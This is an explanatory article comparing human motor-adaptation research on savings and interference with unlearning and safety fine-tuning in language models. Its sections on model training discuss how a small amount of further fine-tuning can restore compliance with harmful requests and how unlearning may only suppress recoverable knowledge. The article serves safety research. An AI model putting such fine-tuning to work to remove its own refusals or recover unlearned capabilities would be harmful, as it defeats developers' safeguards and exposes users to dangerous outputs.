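# Motor learning research on interference and savings, and what it predicts about unlearning and relearning in fine-tuned models

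## Sensorimotor adaptation, fine-tuning and the question that links them

Sensorimotor adaptation is the adjustment of a practised movement to cancel a systematic disturbance, such as a cursor that veers off course or a force that pushes the hand. People adapt within minutes, and they lose the adaptation about as fast once the disturbance stops. But when the disturbance returns, many people cancel it faster than they did the first time, even though nothing in their movements had shown that they remembered it.

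Language models show a pattern that looks similar. A developer can train a model until it no longer answers questions on a dangerous subject or it refuses harmful requests, but a short bout of further training often brings the old behaviour back. Anyone who relies on such training needs to know why it is so easily undone. Motor learning researchers have studied the same kind of question in people for decades.

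### The two adaptation tasks

*Adaptive Representation of Dynamics during Learning of a Motor Task* (Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi, 1994) describes the basic result of early experiments with prism glasses, which shift the visual scene to one side. The wearer reaches for a target and at first misses by the angle of the shift, but learns to hit it with practice. When the glasses come off, the wearer misses by the same angle on the other side. This *aftereffect* shows that the wearer had changed how they turn a seen target into a movement, and that the change lasts after the glasses come off.

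A rotated cursor does the same job on a screen. In *Adaptation to Visuomotor Transformations* (Krakauer, Ghez and Ghilardi, 2005), a person sits at a monitor and slides a hand-held indicator over a tablet, under a shield that hides the arm. Eight targets surround a central starting point, each 4.2 cm from it. One appears each second, and the person makes a fast, straight movement out to it and back, with instructions not to correct the path on the way. Then the computer rotates the cursor's path 30° counterclockwise around the starting point, so the person has to move the hand 30° to the right of the target to hit it. The error was close to 30° in the first round of eight targets, fell steeply over the first 11 rounds, and then declined slowly to about 5° by the 33rd. The equipment can be simpler. Participants in *A software tool for at-home measurement of sensorimotor adaptation* moved the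 cursor with their own mouse or trackpad.

People solve this task partly by deliberately aiming to one side and partly through implicit recalibration, an automatic correction they are not aware of and cannot control, as Tsay, Kim and colleagues explain in *Fundamental processes in sensorimotor learning*.

The second task changes the mechanics of the movement and leaves vision alone. Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi had people hold the handle of a light robot arm and move it 10 cm at a time to targets on a monitor. Motors pushed on the hand with a force that depended on its velocity:

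$$f = Bv$$

Here $v$ is the velocity of the hand, $f$ the force on it and $B$ a fixed two-by-two matrix. The force is zero when the hand is still. With Shadmehr and Mussa-Ivaldi's values for $B$, a hand moving at half a metre per second met a force of roughly 8 newtons, about the weight of an 800-gram object. The force sped the hand up, slowed it down or pushed it sideways, depending on the direction of the reach.

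The first reaches in this field were badly bent. Over the course of 1,000 reaches, the paths straightened until they looked much like those made with the motors off. When the experimenters removed the force on a few randomly chosen reaches, the hand swung the other way, roughly mirroring the early distortion. This suggests that the person had learned to predict the force and push against it, because someone who had merely stiffened the arm would have moved fairly straight. These aftereffects also appeared in a part of the workspace where the person had never felt the force, so the person had learned more than which push to make at each position.

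Later experiments often use a "curl" field, which pushes at right angles to the movement, either clockwise or counterclockwise. Like the rotated cursor, it has an exact opposite, which most interference experiments depend on.

### One session, phase by phase

In *Unlearning versus savings in visuomotor adaptation*, Kitago, Ryan and colleagues (2013) ran a session using the simplest form of the standard design, with a single target and a 30° rotation.

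The experiment begins with a *baseline* of 40 movements, in which the cursor shows the hand's true position, to record each person's natural bias. In the *first learning*, the rotation is on for 80 movements. People in this study still missed by about 7° at the end. During *washout*, the rotation is off for 200 movements. The aftereffect appears, and the new errors bring the hand back to where it started. In *relearning*, the same rotation returns for another 80 movements. The experimenters then compare relearning with the first learning. Kitago and colleagues estimated how strongly each person responded to an error in each phase, and counted a stronger response in relearning as savings.

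Three other groups lost some or all of the adaptation in different ways. One made 200 movements with no cursor. Another made 200 with the cursor locked to the line between start and target, so that every movement looked perfect (an *error clamp*). The third sat idle for about 12 minutes. The no-cursor and error-clamp groups ended at baseline, as the washout group had, but neither showed any savings afterwards. The washout group showed some, though with ten people per group the result fell just short of conventional significance. Savings were strongest in the idle group, which had kept part of the adaptation. The groups were small and the exact ranking may not hold up, but the experiment suggests that current behaviour is a poor guide to the state of a memory.

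Washout can also leave more adaptation behind than is immediately apparent. Hadjiosif, Morehead and Smith (2023), in *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning*, found that after 40 washout movements people's reaches were off by only 1.3° in the adapted direction. When the same people paused for a minute, their next reach was off by almost 5°. Both errors fell to zero only with a washout of 800 movements.

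Kitago and colleagues call any return to baseline "unlearning" because the word leaves open whether the memory has decayed or been overridden by an older habit. In machine learning, the word means a deliberate intervention, so "washout" is the safer term for the motor phase.

### Savings, interference and their relatives

*Savings* is faster relearning of something that no longer shows in current behaviour. Hermann Ebbinghaus first measured it in the nineteenth century, when he found that relearning a forgotten verbal list took less work than learning a new one. Others have since found savings in animal conditioning, eye movements, walking and reaching. In *Individual Differences in Sensorimotor Adaptation Are Conserved Over Time*, people adapted better to a force field a day after first encountering it, and the benefit was still there after a week without practice. *Anti-savings* is slower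 or weaker learning on the second encounter than on the first. Tsay and colleagues describe it for implicit recalibration, which shrinks when people face the same rotation again.

*Anterograde interference* occurs when earlier learning impairs later learning. For example, someone who has just adapted to a clockwise force field adapts to a counterclockwise one more slowly than someone with no prior training.

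In *retrograde interference*, by contrast, later learning impairs an earlier memory. Krakauer and colleagues had people learn a rotation and, five minutes later, its opposite. When these people practiced the first rotation again two days later, their earlier practice helped them less than it helped people who had never learned the opposite rotation.

Experimenters call this design A-B-A. Poor performance on A the second time could mean that B damaged the memory of A, or that B, as the most recent habit, interfered with relearning A, which would be anterograde interference. Krakauer and colleagues put a washout before the final phase to rule out the second explanation.

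*Consolidation* is the process by which a new memory becomes resistant to retrograde interference. In the same experiment, people who learned the opposite rotation a day after the first, instead of five minutes after, relearned the first about as well as people who had never learned the opposite rotation.

According to the *reconsolidation* hypothesis, a recalled memory becomes changeable again and has to stabilise a second time. If that is right, someone who briefly performs yesterday's rotation and then practises its opposite should lose more of yesterday's learning than someone who practises the opposite without the reminder.

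*Spontaneous recovery* is the return of a cancelled adaptation without further training on it. Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, trained 14 people in one curl field and then briefly in its opposite, until the sideways force they produced was near zero or reversed. The robot then held their reaches on a straight line, so they made almost no errors to learn from. Within 10 to 20 reaches they were again pushing against the first field. The effect faded over later reaches.

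### Training a language model and taking something out

A language model is a large network of simple units, and the strengths of the connections between them are called *weights*. During training, the model makes predictions, and the training program measures the error and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Each round of adjustments is called an *update*.

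The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) divides training into stages. In *pretraining*, developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text or other content, which takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. The result is a base model that has broad knowledge but hasn't been trained to behave in any particular way. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a smaller, more specific set of data. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. *Safety fine-tuning* aims to make the model refuse harmful requests and behave as its developers intend, and much of it works by rewarding answers that human raters prefer. It changes the same weights as the earlier training, with the same kind of update.

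*Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge or a particular capability. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, write the goal that most such methods pursue as a sum to make as small as possible:

$$J = \lambda_f L_f + \lambda_r L_r + \gamma\,\Omega$$

$L_f$ is a penalty that falls as the model gets worse at the material it should forget. $L_r$ is the model's error on the material it should keep, and $\Omega$ grows with the distance between the new weights and the old ones. The other symbols set how much each term counts. In the simplest version, *gradient ascent*, $L_f$ is the negative of the ordinary error on the unwanted material, so the training procedure that normally lowers this error now raises it.

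A model can score well on this sum by no longer producing the answer, even if it retains the knowledge. Where a method includes the $\Omega$ term, that term also rewards keeping the weights close to their original values. Xu and colleagues accordingly distinguish suppressing an output, which may leave the underlying influence recoverable, from removing that influence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes unlearning as a targeted way to remove harmful capabilities, but notes that with current algorithms the removal may not last.

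Exact unlearning sets a demanding standard for removal: the result must match a model retrained from scratch without the unwanted data. Such retraining is seldom practical at the scale of pretraining, and for a broad capability it may not even be clear which documents to leave out. Experimenters can still make the comparison on a smaller scale, using a *never-exposed model* that never trained on the material in question. They measure each model's *relearning time*, the number of updates it needs to bring the behaviour up to a fixed level. The unlearned model shows savings if it needs fewer updates than the never-exposed one.

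### Matching the phases

The first learning in the motor session can correspond to either the capability or the safety behaviour in model training.

| Motor session | A capability as first learning | Safety behaviour as first learning |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: truthful cursor | Model before it meets the material | Base model, which complies with harmful requests |
| First learning: rotation on | Pretraining or fine-tuning on the material | Safety fine-tuning |
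| Washout: rotation off | Unlearning, or safety fine-tuning that suppresses the capability | Fine-tuning that undoes the refusals |
| Relearning: same rotation again | Renewed training on the material | Safety fine-tuning a second time |

The same result can mean different things depending on the column used. If a developer trains a model to refuse and an outsider makes it comply again with a small amount of fine-tuning, the middle column classes this as relearning, and its speed may reflect savings. In the right-hand column it is only fast washout, which also occurs in motor learning. Smith and colleagues point out that people can lose an adaptation more quickly than they acquired it. The weight updates are identical under both readings. To support the savings reading, an experimenter needs to show that a never-exposed model that refuses just as reliably takes more fine-tuning to make compliant.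 Testing for savings of the safety behaviour itself requires training the model to refuse again and measuring how much training that takes.

The proportion of new to earlier learning also differs. Kitago's participants practiced 80 movements with the rotation after a lifetime of ordinary reaching. Safety fine-tuning is similar, because it adds a little training to an enormous amount of earlier training. A capability from pretraining is closer to the lifelong habit than to the 80 movements, so the middle column fits less well in this respect, even though it covers the cases that worry people most.

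### Shared mechanism or shared design

Researchers have already applied the design to artificial networks. In *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, Zhou (2026) borrowed the idea of savings from memory research to test whether a language model relearns individual facts faster. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language, then on another until the models had lost the first. These models then relearned the first language 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it.

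So are the similarities signs of a shared mechanism, or only of a shared experimental design?

The second answer is worth taking seriously because savings are very easy to find with this design. Washout returns a few measured outputs to their starting values, but there are far more adjustable quantities in an arm and its nervous system, or in a network with billions of weights, and many different settings of them produce the same outputs. Washout is therefore unlikely to restore the exact setting from which learning began. If the remaining difference favours the previously learned behaviour, relearning is faster, so two systems could both show savings and have nothing else in common.

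Evidence for a shared mechanism has to come from more detailed findings. The case would be somewhat stronger if the same kinds of washout abolished savings in both motor learning and fine-tuned models, or if opposite training interfered on a similar schedule. It would also help to know where the remaining learning is stored, which learning curves can't show. Plantinga and colleagues partly answered this for their speech models. When they replaced the earliest layers with those of a model without the lost language, much of the relearning advantage disappeared.

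Some of the motor findings need translation before they apply to models. A motor memory can consolidate overnight without further practice, whereas a model's weights change only when someone trains it. Spontaneous recovery poses a similar problem. It appears in people while they keep moving with almost no error, but standard training makes essentially no update to a model that has no error to correct. To look for either effect in a model, an experimenter has to replace the waiting or the error-free reaches with something else, and training on unrelated text is the obvious candidate.

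## Experiments on savings in people

When a person corrects quickly for a rotation they have experienced before, they may be remembering where to aim or recalibrating faster without noticing. The learning curve looks the same either way because it records only where the hand went. Researchers have spent more than a decade devising ways to tell the two apart. There is now good evidence that people remember where to aim, but researchers still disagree about whether the implicit recalibration also gets faster.

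### Remembering where to aim

In 2011, Huang and colleagues proposed that savings come from a memory for successful actions. Kitago and colleagues, some of whom had worked on that study, explain that people remember the movements that worked during the first learning and recall them when the rotation returns. In this account, the memory is separate from error-driven recalibration and depends on the basal ganglia rather than the cerebellum.

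Morehead, Qasim and colleagues (2015), in *Savings upon Re-Aiming in Visuomotor Adaptation*, proposed more specifically that people recall an aiming strategy. They first had four groups of ten people practise with a rotation of 15°, 30°, 45° or 60° for 80 movements, complete 160 washout movements, and then practise with the same rotation again. Only the 45° and 60° groups relearned faster. This suggests that people recalled a strategy because, as Tsay and colleagues explain in their review, deliberate aiming grows with the rotation, whereas implicit learning stays about the same size across a wide range of rotations.

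Morehead and colleagues then interrupted the relearning. Ten people faced a 45° rotation for the second time, and over the first six movements they turned the hand by 26.8° on average, 16.8° more than at the same stage when they first learned it. After the seventh movement, the experimenter told them that the rotation would be off for two movements and asked them to reach straight for the target. The hand angle immediately fell by 30°, to within about 4° of its value before the rotation returned. People can't drop implicit recalibration on request, so nearly all of the fast relearning must have come from aiming.

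In another experiment, people used a ring of numbers around the target to state their aim before each movement. Subtracting the stated aim from the hand's direction gives an estimate of the implicit part of learning. With a 45° rotation, the hand turned 28° further early in relearning than early in the first learning, and the stated aim shifted by 24° between the same two periods. The implicit part showed no reliable savings, although with ten people in the group, a modest effect could have gone undetected.

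A colour cue could produce savings even before people experienced an error in relearning. The cursor turned red whenever the rotation was on. On the first red-cursor movement of relearning, people in the 45° group turned their hand 19° further than on the first one of original learning. Morehead and colleagues remark that "savings" is something of a misnomer here because, in their view, people never forgot the strategy and only had to decide when to use it. If so, washout had stopped people from aiming without erasing what they had learned.

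It is harder to settle whether people remember a strategy or a successful movement. When people who had trained on a 45° rotation later faced a 30° rotation in the opposite direction, nine out of ten made the error worse on their second movement by moving in the direction that had worked before. Either kind of memory would produce that mistake. *Savings for visuomotor adaptation require prior history of error, not prior repetition* (Leow, de Rugy and colleagues, 2016) argues against the account of Huang and colleagues.

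Haith, Huberdeau and Krakauer (2015), in *The Influence of Movement Preparation Time on the Expression of Visuomotor Learning and Savings*, separated the components by time pressure instead of instructions. Fourteen people practised with a 30° rotation on two successive days, with a short washout at the end of the first. On each trial they heard four tones, half a second apart, and had to start moving on the fourth. Usually the target was visible for the full 1.5 seconds, but on one trial in five it jumped to the other side about 300 milliseconds before the movement, leaving very little time to work out an aim. People adapted faster on the second day than on the first when they had the full time, by roughly 10°, but not when they were rushed.

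The comparison of rushed trials used data from only ten people. Haith and colleagues calculated that this was enough to detect a difference of 6°, but they could have missed a smaller one.

Haith and colleagues found savings with a 30° rotation, where Morehead and colleagues had found none. But people in one of Morehead's 30° groups were also aiming, since their hand angle fell by 8° when the experimenter told them to stop aiming. They had apparently aimed just as far during the first learning, so there was no improvement to measure when they relearned.

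### Weaker implicit learning on the second encounter

Avraham, Morehead and colleagues (2021), in *Reexposure to a sensorimotor perturbation produces opposite effects on explicit and implicit learning processes*, found that implicit learning gets weaker when people face a perturbation again, rather than proceeding at the same pace each time, as it might if savings come from aiming.

In their first experiment, 24 people reached for red and blue targets in a mixed order. A red target meant that the cursor would veer off by 45° and the person should make it hit the target. A blue target meant that there would be no cursor and the person should drop any strategy and reach straight for the target. Blue-target reaches therefore measured implicit learning, while red-target reaches measured total learning. Each learning phase had 40 rounds of four red-target reaches and ten rounds of blue-target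 reaches. After each phase, people did ten rounds with no cursor to measure the aftereffect. Between the phases, they made 40 rounds of washout reaches with an accurate cursor. The washout included pauses to check for hidden remains of the adaptation.

By the end of the first learning, people turned the hand by 41° for red targets and 17° for blue ones. The difference came from aiming, which supplied more than half of the correction for red targets. Early in relearning, they turned the hand almost 19° further for red targets than they had early in the first learning. They also started moving sooner, after 695 milliseconds instead of 858, as expected if they already knew what to do. But the aftereffect was 3.5° smaller after relearning than after the first learning.

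The results for the blue-target reaches were less clear. These reaches were about 3° larger early in relearning and about 2° smaller late in it, and the late difference fell just short of significance. Avraham and colleagues suspect that people sometimes aimed during these reaches. People aimed further to the side early in relearning, so anyone who occasionally forgot to stop aiming would have seemed to show implicit savings.

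### Clamped feedback

To remove the leak, Avraham and colleagues used clamped feedback, in which the cursor moves outward as the hand does, but always along a fixed line, here 15° to one side of the target. The experimenter explains and demonstrates this, then asks the person to ignore the cursor and reach straight for the target. Since no hand movement can bring the cursor to the target, nobody has a reason to aim elsewhere.

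The hand drifts anyway. Over many reaches it moves further and further to the side opposite the cursor, because the sensorimotor system treats the offset as an error and corrects for it. In the laboratory experiment everyone reported afterwards that they had always aimed at the target, and no one had noticed the drift. The method also keeps the error constant. With an ordinary rotation, good aiming shrinks the error that remains on the screen, so a change in strategy can alter the conditions for implicit learning as well. (Kitago and colleagues' error clamp was different, because it showed people no error at all.)

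Avraham and colleagues gave 16 people 100 rounds of clamped feedback, then reversed the clamp until the hand came back close to the target. After at least 30 rounds of truthful feedback, they repeated the original clamp for another 100 rounds. The second time, the drift was 3.3° smaller late in learning and the aftereffect was 5° smaller. In an online replication, 48 people using their own computers showed reductions of 1.6° and 3.4°.

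The weakening seems to occur only when people take a break from the clamp and then return to it. In a control group of 16 who had the same clamp for 270 rounds without a break, drift reached a plateau and stayed there. This makes it unlikely that people just stop responding to an error they have seen hundreds of times. One possible explanation is interference from the opposite errors that people meet during washout.

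Avraham and colleagues then searched the literature and found 13 experiments, from nine papers, that had measured implicit learning twice with a washout in between. Most of the papers had not reported the comparison or had mentioned it only in passing, so they often had to calculate it from the original data. In most of the experiments, implicit learning was weaker the second time, most clearly late in learning and in the aftereffects. Every experiment with a moderate effect in the other direction had used the alternating design, which may let aiming affect the measure of implicit learning.

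More practice does not seem to strengthen the implicit part either. In *Implicit Visuomotor Adaptation Remains Limited after Several Days of Training*, 12 people trained on a 45° rotation for an hour a day, and the implicit part went from 16.7° on the first day to 13.9° on the fifth. People differed so much by then that the decline may be due to chance.

### Evidence for implicit savings

Several studies nonetheless suggest that learning can speed up without any help from strategy, with varying degrees of directness.

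In *Both fast and slow learning processes contribute to savings following sensorimotor adaptation*, Coltman, Cashaback and Gribble (2019) tested people in a force field and analysed data from 46 who did the same session twice, five minutes apart. Each session had 60 reaches without force, 125 in a curl field, 15 in the opposite field and 50 along a channel that kept the hand on a straight path. They fitted a model with two learning processes, one that learns and forgets quickly and one that does both slowly. The estimated learning rates of both processes were higher in the second session.

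If the slow process is implicit learning, as some researchers assume, this would be implicit savings. Coltman and colleagues did not test that assumption by asking people what they were aiming at or telling them to stop aiming, and they estimated the two learning rates from a model instead of measuring each separately.

Yin and Wei (2020) exposed people to conditions that promote implicit learning, such as clamped feedback, and found that they later learned an ordinary 30° rotation faster than people without that experience. Avraham and colleagues object that an abrupt 30° rotation also prompts deliberate aiming, which could explain the faster learning. They also point to a control group in the same study that learned the 30° rotation twice and reported their aim before every reach. Implicit learning in that group was weaker the second time.

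The best evidence for implicit savings comes from Hadjiosif and colleagues. Forty people learned a 30° rotation, reaching to one target about every three seconds, then relearned it after an 800-movement washout. By the tenth movement, they had corrected 63% of the rotation in the first learning and about 82% in relearning. After that much washout, leftover adaptation can't explain the improvement.

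Hadjiosif and colleagues used the one-minute pauses to split this learning into a *volatile* part, which disappeared during a pause, and a *persistent* part, which remained. At the tenth movement, the volatile part was 22% of the full correction in the first learning and 52% in relearning. The persistent part shrank by about ten percentage points, which is anti-savings.

In a further experiment, another 40 people were asked to drop any strategy just before and just after the pause. Implicit learning showed savings of 14 percentage points, nearly all in the volatile part. Explicit learning showed none, but people did little deliberate aiming in this set-up, so it was a poor test of explicit savings. The persistent part did not weaken in this group, so the evidence for anti-savings is less secure than the evidence for savings.

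Hadjiosif and colleagues tested 25 people a day after training and found that they had kept about 9° of a 30° rotation. People with more persistent learning on the first day kept more, while the amount of volatile learning made no difference to how much they kept. So the part of learning that lasts overnight is not the part that speeds up relearning. The researchers conclude that an ability to adapt faster survives the washout, and that implicit savings do not depend on a stored memory of the adapted movement.

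They also suggest that their result differs from Avraham's because Avraham and colleagues used four targets, which would have left less of the volatile learning that shows savings. Volatile learning fades with a time constant of about 20 seconds. With a single target and three seconds between reaches, 86% of it carries over to the next reach. With eight targets in rotation, only about 30% would remain by the next reach to the same target.

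### Implicit aiming and implicit recalibration

Wang, Lam and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Implicit sensorimotor adaptation comprises distinct mechanisms for action selection and execution*, that researchers have been measuring two kinds of implicit learning under one name. *Implicit recalibration* adjusts how the body carries out a chosen movement. *Implicit aiming* unconsciously changes which movement the person chooses.

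To isolate implicit aiming, they did not show the cursor until 1.5 seconds after the reach, a delay that almost eliminates recalibration. They then raised the rotation by half a degree per movement to 70° and brought it back down to 25°, so that no fixed strategy would work for long. At three points they removed the cursor and told the 19 participants to reach straight for the target, but the reaches still went 10° to 14° to the side. Wang and colleagues found no adaptation when they showed people a clamped cursor with the same delay and told them to ignore it, so implicit aiming seems to require trying to hit the target with the cursor.

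These people could switch off a deliberate strategy. In practice blocks, they countered a sudden 70° rotation and then went back to normal reaching almost immediately when told to, so a failure to switch off a strategy is unlikely to explain their remaining error. In a further experiment, Wang and colleagues described the coming rotation in detail to one group and told another that people's sense of where their hand is tends to drift when they can't see it. Both groups then corrected for the same rotation about equally well. Compared with the earlier experiment, though, the remaining sideways error was 6° smaller in the group that knew about the rotation and 9° larger in the group that expected drift. If implicit aiming were a habit or a response to reward, the instructions should have made no difference. The result suggests that people attribute part of the error to their own arm and keep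 correcting for that part after they are told the rotation is gone.

The test of savings combined these methods with time pressure, showing the target 250 milliseconds before the person had to move. One group learned a 30° rotation with delayed feedback, which should leave only implicit aiming. The other group saw a 30° clamp without delay, which should leave only implicit recalibration. Both groups learned for 180 movements, went through a washout, and then relearned for another 180. They learned at a similar pace the first time. In relearning, the implicit aiming group was faster than before, most clearly at the start, while the recalibration group learned less than before, most clearly towards the end. The analysis included 43 people, and the difference between the groups was large and highly significant.

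However, the groups also had different washouts. The implicit aiming group made 120 reaches with truthful feedback, while the recalibration group made 135 with the clamp reversed. Opposite errors may weaken relearning by themselves, so the comparison confounds the type of learning with the type of washout. In Avraham's first experiment, the implicit aftereffect shrank after a washout with truthful feedback, which somewhat reduces this concern. An experiment that gave both groups the same washout would be better.

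If Wang and colleagues are right, the earlier findings do not conflict. Clamped feedback allows only implicit recalibration, so it produces anti-savings. An ordinary cursor with a modest rotation, as in Hadjiosif's experiments, also allows implicit aiming, which can produce savings overall.

Haith and colleagues found no savings in rushed reaches, even though these should have allowed implicit aiming. The savings may have been too small to detect. In Wang's time-pressure experiment, implicit aiming totaled only about 9°, so the savings within it may well have been below 6°. Implicit aiming is also not the same as Hadjiosif's volatile learning, because both kinds of implicit learning declined when Wang and colleagues inserted one-minute breaks. Implicit aiming dropped by almost 7° after the first break and by about 2° after later ones, while recalibration dropped by about 4° each time.

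### What happens between the two encounters

Savings also depend on how the first learning is undone. In Kitago and colleagues' experiment, some savings survived an ordinary washout, but none survived the same number of movements without a cursor or with an error clamp. This suggests that savings don't come only from a slowly fading remainder of the first learning, because all three groups would then have relearned at about the same rate. Kitago and colleagues suggest that people take the sudden errors at the start of washout as a sign that the situation has changed, so they switch back to their old way of reaching and retain the new one. Without such a sign, the adaptation itself fades. It faded much less in people who sat idle for the same 12 minutes, so losing it seems to require movement.

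Reaches without error seem unlikely to erase a deliberate strategy, which people should be able to remember for 12 minutes. But the savings in Kitago's experiment may have been largely implicit, since its design, with one target and a 30° rotation, was close to Hadjiosif's. The result also needs replication, since a marginal effect in one small group and no effect in another do not prove that the groups differ.

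A later study, *The decay and consolidation of effector-independent motor memories*, partly supports the finding. People learned with one arm and then faced the same perturbation with the other. A series of error-free reaches immediately after learning abolished savings in the untrained arm, but the savings survived when people rested for six waking hours before those reaches. Error-free practice may therefore destroy savings only while the memory is fresh.

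### Established and disputed savings

Explicit savings are well established, at least for large rotations. Experiments using instructions, aim reports, time limits and colour cues all support them, and the effects are often larger than 15°. It is also fairly certain that savings can outlast a complete washout, because Hadjiosif and colleagues found them after 800 washout movements. Many older studies provide weaker evidence of this. Hadjiosif and colleagues calculate that the adaptation left after 40 washout movements could account for most of the savings reported in one well-known earlier experiment.

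The evidence that implicit recalibration shows anti-savings is nearly as strong. The clamped-feedback experiments come from one laboratory and its collaborators, but the 13 earlier experiments include data from other groups that were not looking for the effect.

Implicit savings are harder to judge. Hadjiosif and Wang both found them in experiments that largely excluded strategy, so the claim that savings are always explicit looks wrong. But they disagree about the source, and no single experiment has yet tested their two explanations against each other. Avraham and colleagues limit their conclusion to this kind of reaching task, because eye movements and conditioned blinking also show savings. Walking may be another exception. In *Younger and Late Middle-Aged Adults Exhibit Different Patterns of Cognitive-Motor Interference During Locomotor Adaptation*, people adapted their gait while doing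 a demanding mental task, which should have made a strategy harder to form, but their savings were unaffected.

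## Experiments on interference in people

To test whether someone retains any of an adaptation after losing it, an experimenter first has to make them lose it, usually with a long run of normal reaches. But those reaches are practice too, and recent work suggests they can interfere with what the person learns next. Most interference experiments study a stronger version of this problem, in which people practise the opposite perturbation. They show that interference depends on how long people practise and how long they wait.

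### What the A-B and A-B-A designs measure

The A-B design isolates anterograde interference. People learn perturbation A and then its opposite, B. The experimenter compares their learning of B with that of people who never learned A, or with their own earlier learning of A. Damage to the memory of A can't affect this result, because the experimenter doesn't test A again.

The A-B-A design adds a final test on A, where both kinds of interference can appear. People who skip B usually relearn A faster than they first learned it. If practising B removes this benefit, the learning curve alone can't show whether B damaged the memory of A or only got in the way of relearning it. Sing and Smith (2010), in *Reduction in Learning Rates Associated with Anterograde Interference*, note that reported retrograde effects are fairly small, around 10 to 20%, while anterograde effects are often much larger.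 Slight damage to A is therefore easy to miss.

Experimenters can separate the effects by varying the delay between A and B. If the memory of A consolidates, B should damage it less after a day than after five minutes, whereas the delay should not change how much the habit of B interferes with the final test. Experimenters can also add a washout between B and the final test to weaken that habit.

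### Opposite rotations after five minutes and after a day

Krakauer and colleagues used both methods. In their first experiment, four groups of six people practised a 30° rotation for 33 rounds of eight targets and returned to it a week later, with no washout. One group did nothing in between. The others practised the opposite rotation five minutes, two and a half hours or 24 hours after the first. The group that did nothing relearned much faster, but the other three barely improved. Waiting longer before the opposite rotation didn't reduce the interference and, if anything, increased it.

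Krakauer and colleagues suspected that an anterograde effect produced this result, which looks as if rotation memories never consolidate. They ruled out a simple leftover of the opposite rotation because people's first errors in the final test were about the same size as a beginner's, and a leftover would have made them larger. However, leftovers from the two rotations could have cancelled each other out. They suggest that people still had the first memory but failed to retrieve it because they associated the task with the last rotation they had practised.

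The delay did matter in the second experiment, which added a washout and held the final test two days after the first learning. Practising the opposite rotation after five minutes reduced the benefit of the first learning, but practising it after a day did not detectably do so. If the memory of the opposite rotation had only interfered with performance at the final test, the people who waited a day should have shown more interference, because they had practised it more recently. The experiment therefore points to retrograde interference that fades as the memory consolidates. But it had only six people per group, so the lack of a significant effect after a day is weak evidence that the interference had gone. Caithness and colleagues (2004) also could not replicate the finding.

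In the third experiment, people practised the first rotation for 66 rounds instead of 33. The opposite rotation then no longer reduced the benefit, even when they practised it only five minutes later. Their final error on the first rotation was only slightly lower with the extra practice, at 4.5° instead of 4.9°, so they seem to have gained this resistance by spending more time in the adapted state. Krakauer and colleagues also gave three more people 66 rounds of each rotation, and they improved just as much, which suggests that the protection didn't depend on practising the first rotation longer than the second.

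The fourth experiment measured forgetting. People improved more when they relearned after one day than after two. Yet the group in the first experiment that waited a week and had no washout improved more than any other in the study. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that a washout reduces both interference from the opposite rotation and the benefit of having learned the first rotation.

Miall, Jenkinson and Kulkarni (2004), in *Adaptation to rotated visual feedback*, argued against retrograde interference. They had people learn a rotation with a joystick, then the opposite one, and then tested them on the first again. They found no evidence that the second rotation had damaged the memory of the first, and attributed the whole impairment to anterograde effects. Their conclusion covers only short intervals, when people have just learned the opposite rotation and its anterograde effect could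 hide a modest loss of the first memory. It also depends on their measure of interference, which was people's initial performance. They found that the rate of learning was unaffected.

### Length of the first training

Someone who goes straight from A to B starts with a larger error than a beginner because they are still compensating for A, but they may learn B at a normal speed. Sing and Smith therefore started measuring B once people had returned to baseline, and compared the next 25 reaches with the first 25 of A.

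The experiment used curl fields and the A-B design. Five groups practised the first field for 13, 41, 112, 230 or 369 reaches, and then all practised the opposite field for about 115. On roughly one reach in seven, the robot held the hand on a straight path and recorded how hard the person pushed sideways, which showed how much of the force they had learned to expect.

Even 13 reaches in the first field slowed learning of the second. Interference increased with more practice but levelled off somewhere between 15 and 40 reaches. People in the groups with longer training learned about 53% less over those 25 reaches than they had at the start of the first field.

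To test whether interference depends on how strongly people are pushing when the field reverses, Sing and Smith had another group make 230 reaches in a field of half the strength. This group ended up pushing sideways with 1.5 newtons, compared with 2.2 newtons in the 13-reach group, but showed significantly more interference. So the length of practice matters separately from the level of performance it produces. Sing and Smith explain this with a model that combines a fast and a slow learning process. Krakauer's third experiment suggests something similar, since extra practice protected a memory without visibly improving performance.

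### How long interference lasts

In *The Origins of Anterograde Interference in Visuomotor Adaptation*, Lerner, Albert and colleagues (2020) measured people's starting point and learning rate separately. They tested 93 people with a joystick and 30° rotations. Four groups practised one rotation for 66 rounds of eight targets, then the opposite rotation after a break of five minutes, one hour, six hours or 24 hours. A control group learned only the second rotation.

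All four groups started the second rotation with their hand still turned the wrong way. This bias shrank with time, but after 24 hours people kept nearly half of the first adaptation. The learning rate recovered much sooner, with people learning more slowly than the control group after five minutes and one hour, but not detectably so after six or 24 hours. A model fitted to each person's reaches suggested that the slower groups responded less strongly to their errors, rather than forgetting more between rounds. The pattern was the same when Lerner and colleagues left out the early reaches, which had unusually large errors.

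Many older A-B-A experiments averaged performance over the first part of the final test, which combined the starting bias with the learning rate. If slower learning wears off within about six hours, it is unlikely to explain why people relearn A like beginners a day after practising B, but a lingering bias towards B could still make their first attempts worse.

The recovery may take longer for implicit learning. In *Competition between parallel sensorimotor learning systems* (2022), Albert, Jang and colleagues repeated the test but gave people very little time to prepare each movement, which limits deliberate aiming. Learning of the opposite rotation was still impaired after 24 hours. People in the earlier study may have used strategies to make up for weaker implicit learning. Albert and colleagues are cautious about this explanation because they were comparing two separate experiments, and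 the earlier one did not measure implicit learning on its own.

Interference may disappear entirely within a week. In *Time Course of Reach Adaptation and Proprioceptive Recalibration during Visuomotor Learning*, people returned after seven days to learn the opposite rotation. Their reaches without a cursor were off by only 1°, compared with 14.5° straight after training, and they learned the new rotation as readily as the first. Krakauer's first experiment did find interference after a week, but it tested people on a rotation they had already learned, so interference could remove the benefit of that earlier learning.

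### Normal reaches as a source of interference

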